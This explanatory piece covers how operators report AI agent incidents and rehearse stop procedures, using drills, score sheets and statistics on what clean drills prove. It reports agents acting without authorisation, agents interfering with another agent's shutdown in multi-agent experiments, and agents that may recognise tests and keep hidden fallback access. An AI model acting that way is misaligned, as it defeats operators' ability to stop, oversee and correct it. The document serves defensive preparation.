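NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. An operator that has had a control incident will usually need to do both, but it should first tell the people whose systems the agent entered, because they may still need to cancel keys the agent holds.

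The agencies want operators to give timelines and transcripts to the victims' responders too. This can be a large task. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their past actions.

Operators next file the reports that the law requires, such as those on cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and may also need to inform the police. The voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA should also cover near-misses and explain what the agent did without instruction and why, since a list of compromised machines would look much like a report of any other break-in.

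The guidance recommends public disclosure as early as feasible, where appropriate. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. If a similar limit had applied to notices to victims, counted from the day the developer knew, the Philadelphia police would have heard about the false tip by 1 October instead of on 7 October.

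The Mitiga executive also advises victims to treat the event as an intrusion and report it to CISA, the police, their industry's security group and any platform whose services the agent abused. The hospital can report it on the first day, because an intrusion is reportable whether the agent was misbehaving or hijacked. The executive would also like companies to publish their near-misses, because the developer can see what its agent requested but only the company can see what those requests did.

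Outside checks make a public report more credible. OpenAI had advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, test its understanding of the July attack before it published its findings in August. Wijk and colleagues state at the start of their separate report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, so readers can tell where the gaps are.

Lawyers may prefer to keep an investigation confidential in case of a lawsuit. Green notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure, and she advises companies to plan for it. An operator can keep its lawyers' analysis private and still send each victim a plain list of times, accounts and addresses on the day it discovers the intrusion.

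## Testing stop procedures before they are needed

OpenAI learned during a real breach, on 20 September 2026, that its automatic stop didn't work. A rehearsal might have revealed the fault earlier, when it could do no harm.

Sygnia, an incident response firm, surveyed 600 senior security decision-makers in 2026. According to TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make*, 99% of organisations had a formal incident response plan, but 73% of security leaders said they wouldn't be fully ready to use it if a major attack came the next day. Sygnia has a commercial interest in this result, and it asked about cyberattacks in general, not AI agents specifically. Still, the main weaknesses the article identifies, unclear authority and unrehearsed escalation, would also delay stopping an agent.

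### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. The agents must be working as a team during the drill, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do, such as one agent protecting another. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports an experiment on 17 models in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

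Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a similar drill for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor, and withdraws its permission halfway through. The manufacturer could adapt this for its invoice agent:

1. Build copies of the payment and accounting systems, so that no real money moves.
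2. Start a realistic job, in which the agent launches 12 sub-agents and 24 scripts and queues four payments.
3. Withdraw permission halfway through, using the procedure that the duty officer would use in an emergency.
4. Search the records of the test bank, the key issuer, the host and the model provider for anything that happened after the order.
5. Try the old keys, and wait long enough for any scheduled job to start.

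If all the agents halt when they receive the stop signal, nobody learns whether an enforced stop, such as cancelling their keys, would have worked. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the drill, replacing the agent with a simple program that ignores stop signals and keeps trying every key and tool it has.

### What to prepare first

The operator needs an inventory of its agents. TechRadar recommends recording each agent's owner, its access and the model it runs on. To prepare for a stop, the operator should also record the agent's host, the sub-agents it may start and where it can write. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop also wanted records of data sources and dependencies on other companies. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests a quick check that would expose a poor inventory. The operator picks a service account at random and times how long it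 takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach.

A named person must be on call at every hour with the authority to order a stop and the access to carry it out. SANS asks whether anyone would receive a page within the hour on a Saturday. An hour would be too long for the invoice agent, so the manufacturer needs a second person to contact if the first doesn't answer within a few minutes, and an automatic pause on payments if neither answers.

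The operator also needs emergency contacts at its bank, hosts and model providers. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in its guidance that responders may have to cut an agent's links to the infrastructure running its model, which may require the provider's help. The operator should call each number during a drill. It should also have an outsider send a test report to its own contact point, because reports can go unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did for more than 35 hours.

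Finally, people need a way to do the essential work without the agent. If 60 supplier payments are due and a clerk needs four minutes to enter each one by hand, two clerks need two hours, assuming they still have working logins and know which suppliers can't wait. Eurasia Review recommends practising manual work so that dependence on the AI never makes it impractical to withdraw its authority.

### Scoring a drill

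A drill can measure the three delays described earlier: the times to detect, decide and stop. The agents count as stopped only after the last action by any part of the group. A drill can also measure the time to confirm the stop, which runs from that last action until independent records show that no output, process, access or persistence remains.

Suppose the manufacturer now applies its 20-minute hold to every payment to a new payee. It allows five minutes each to detect the problem, decide to stop the agent and stop it, which leaves five minutes to spare. The drill team uses the agent's key to send the test bank a payment order for an unlisted account every minute, and timing starts with the first order. The figures in this example are invented.

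| Measure | Limit | Tuesday, 11:00 | Saturday, 02:00 | What a miss points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 5 min | 2 min | 3 min | Monitoring |
| Time to decide | 5 min | 3 min | 31 min | Duty roster or authority |
| Time to stop | 5 min | 1 min | 55 min | Token lifetimes, or a route nobody blocked |
| Time to confirm | 2 hours | 25 min | 3 hours | Access to other companies' records |
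| Processes reached by the order | All 37 | 37 | 35 | Inventory or job numbers |
| False stops | None | None | Payroll agent | Shared keys, or too broad an order |
| Essential service lost | 2 hours | 40 min | 5 hours | Manual procedure |
| **Result** | | **Pass** | **Fail** | |

On Saturday, the roster had an old phone number for the first person, and the second didn't know that she could act alone. By the time she gave the stop order, 34 minutes after the first unwanted payment order, the hold had expired on about 15 of the payments. The stop order missed two scripts that had started without a job number, which kept running until their token expired. It also halted the payroll agent, which shared a key with the invoice agent. None of these faults would have shown up on Tuesday, when the usual staff were at their desks and every script happened to have a job number.

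The score sheet should include both the share of processes reached and the share of requests those processes were sending. The order reached 35 of 37 processes, or 95%, but if the two remaining scripts were sending half of the group's requests, it reached only half of the activity. To count false stops, the drill team should also plant innocent alerts, such as a real supplier's change of bank account, and see whether staff shut down more than they need to.

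Eurasia Review warns that an average response time can hide occasional delays beyond a critical deadline. If nine drills each take six minutes from the first unwanted action to the last and a tenth takes 35, the average is under nine minutes, well within the 20-minute hold. But at that rate, one emergency in ten would outlast the hold and cost the manufacturer money.

### How much a clean record proves

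If a stop procedure fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent drills in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a stop procedure passes all *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of passing them all. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above about 20. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

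| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. One failure in 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%, and the manufacturer would need roughly 470 drills with no second failure to bring it down to 1%.

A drill that stops 37 processes at once counts as one drill, because a single fault could affect them all. At one drill a week, 300 drills would take almost six years, and the manufacturer will have changed the model several times by then. Eurasia Review recommends a new assessment after any change of model, tool, permission or delegation. Drills run before such a change are much weaker evidence that the procedure still works.

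The manufacturer could run 300 automated drills overnight on its copies. These would test the technical stop but not whether anyone answers the phone. Because the drills would share the same servers and settings, all 300 could miss a fault that appears only under other conditions. Varying the load, the host and the moment of the stop makes the drills more informative. Staff can also check whether every process ended whenever they stop a run for maintenance. This takes little effort and gives the agent no sign of a test.

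### Agents that recognise a test

Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently in testing environments. Suppose an agent recognises a fraction *q* of drills and always stops in those, but otherwise ignores the stop signal with probability *f*. It then fails a drill with probability (1 − *q*) × *f*, and 300 drills without a failure show only that this product is below about 1%. If the agent recognises half of the drills, *f* could be 2%. If it recognises 90%, *f* could be 10%, the same limit that 30 clean drills would give for an agent that recognised none. If it recognises 99%, the 300 drills put almost no limit on *f*.

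Nobody knows *q*, but an operator can try to lower it. Unannounced drills help if they leave out the usual clues that they are tests, such as test accounts with obvious names, a calendar entry the agent can read or the same wording each time. They also test the staff under realistic conditions. One person should know about the drill and be able to call it off. The bank and host should have a code word, given by phone, so that they don't treat the drill as a real emergency.

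An agent may behave differently if it recognises a drill. For enforced stops, testing with a program written to ignore stop signals avoids this problem, because the program behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. But it tries only the ways around a stop that its programmers thought of. A real agent that recognises a drill might save a second account for later. A drill in which nothing gets around the stop is better evidence that the known routes are closed than that no others exist.

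Outside testers know less about which failures the operator expects, so they are more likely to try others. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two infrastructure organisations that had asked for them, the results of which CISA published in August 2026. At one, the testers broke into several workstations and spread through the network without the security team flagging them. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first attempt. Two organisations that volunteered are too few to establish a general rate, and the attackers were people rather than AI agents, but the first organisation could not have learned of this weakness from its own alerts.

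An auditor can also choose the time of a drill, collect the records directly from the bank and host, and decide whether a doubtful result counts as a pass. Financial Express reports that Governor Newsom's order in California calls for ongoing independent checks on shutoffs. Repeated checks are useful because a single certificate would soon be out of date.

### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is cheaper than a drill. A facilitator describes an incident to the people who would handle it, and they talk through what they would do. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports advice to set measurable objectives beforehand and add realistic obstacles, such as failed tools or a technology chief stuck in a lift. The manufacturer could find out in an hour that nobody knows who may call the bank, but not whether a cancelled key still works.

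In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In the two exercises of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, companies and governments practised working together on AI security incidents. The exercise by Smith and colleagues, in which the players wanted to shut down machines they couldn't identify, has the most detailed published results. It revealed a gap in the government's knowledge, but nobody had to stop a running agent. *Train as you fight* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary, argues that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and plans alone leave blind spots.

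### What the federal guidance asks for

According to the National Law Review, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes drills among its practices for organisational readiness, along with severity scoring, channels for incoming reports and independent external auditors. Severity scores let a company decide in advance whom to call. The manufacturer could give an event one point if money has left the company, one if an outsider is affected and one if the agent is still active, and call the finance director when the score reaches two. In a drill, the duty officer can score a simulated event, and the team can compare that score with the one it intended the event to receive.

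The agencies also want operators to test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. The Vanguard USA quotes a restriction that operators should use AI systems for this testing only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

Near-misses, which the agencies ask companies to report voluntarily, also help companies assess their stop procedures. If a clerk halts an agent just before it makes a wrong payment, the company can fill in the same score sheet as for a drill. One such record may be better evidence than several successful drills, because an agent may recognise a drill as a test. But a company that records only the near-misses it handled well will overrate its procedures.

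NIST's current incident guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is about cybersecurity. NIST said in its November 2026 workshop report that it plans to update this guidance. According to MeriTalk, Part A of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Stop procedures for an agent that nobody has hacked belong mainly in Part B, which is less certain than Part A. NIST also plans a community of interest that could hold tabletop exercises, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) mentions possible new resources to help model developers prepare.

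### The cost of drills

Stopping an agent interrupts whatever depends on it. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing a model could disrupt businesses overnight, and that a switch used too aggressively could cause economic harm. A company might reasonably hesitate to test a stop procedure, because the test would cause a smaller version of this disruption.

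Most drills can avoid interrupting real work by using copies and simulated changes. Those that do interrupt it let staff find out what fails while they can still turn the agent back on. Tsipursky adds that testing doesn't require giving up useful AI. Agents can begin with limited functions and gain permissions as they pass tests.

That is more workable than Homeland Security News Wire's rule that agents should have no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey a stop order, because no number of successful drills can make an organisation sure of that. The manufacturer could instead cap the agent's daily spending at an amount the company could afford to lose if the stop failed.

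Full drills with staff still cost money, say €6,000 each. In the payments case, taking the measures in the wrong order cost the manufacturer an extra €216,000. If such an incident has a 10% chance of happening in a year and practice would reliably prevent the mistake, drills save an average of €21,600 a year, enough to cover three but not four. Even one drill would hardly be worth the cost for an agent that only reads public price lists.

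Small companies may be unable to afford even that, and according to ITPro they are also more likely to depend on the same few models. They could ask an agent vendor for the score sheets from its latest drills, including the failures, before signing a contract.
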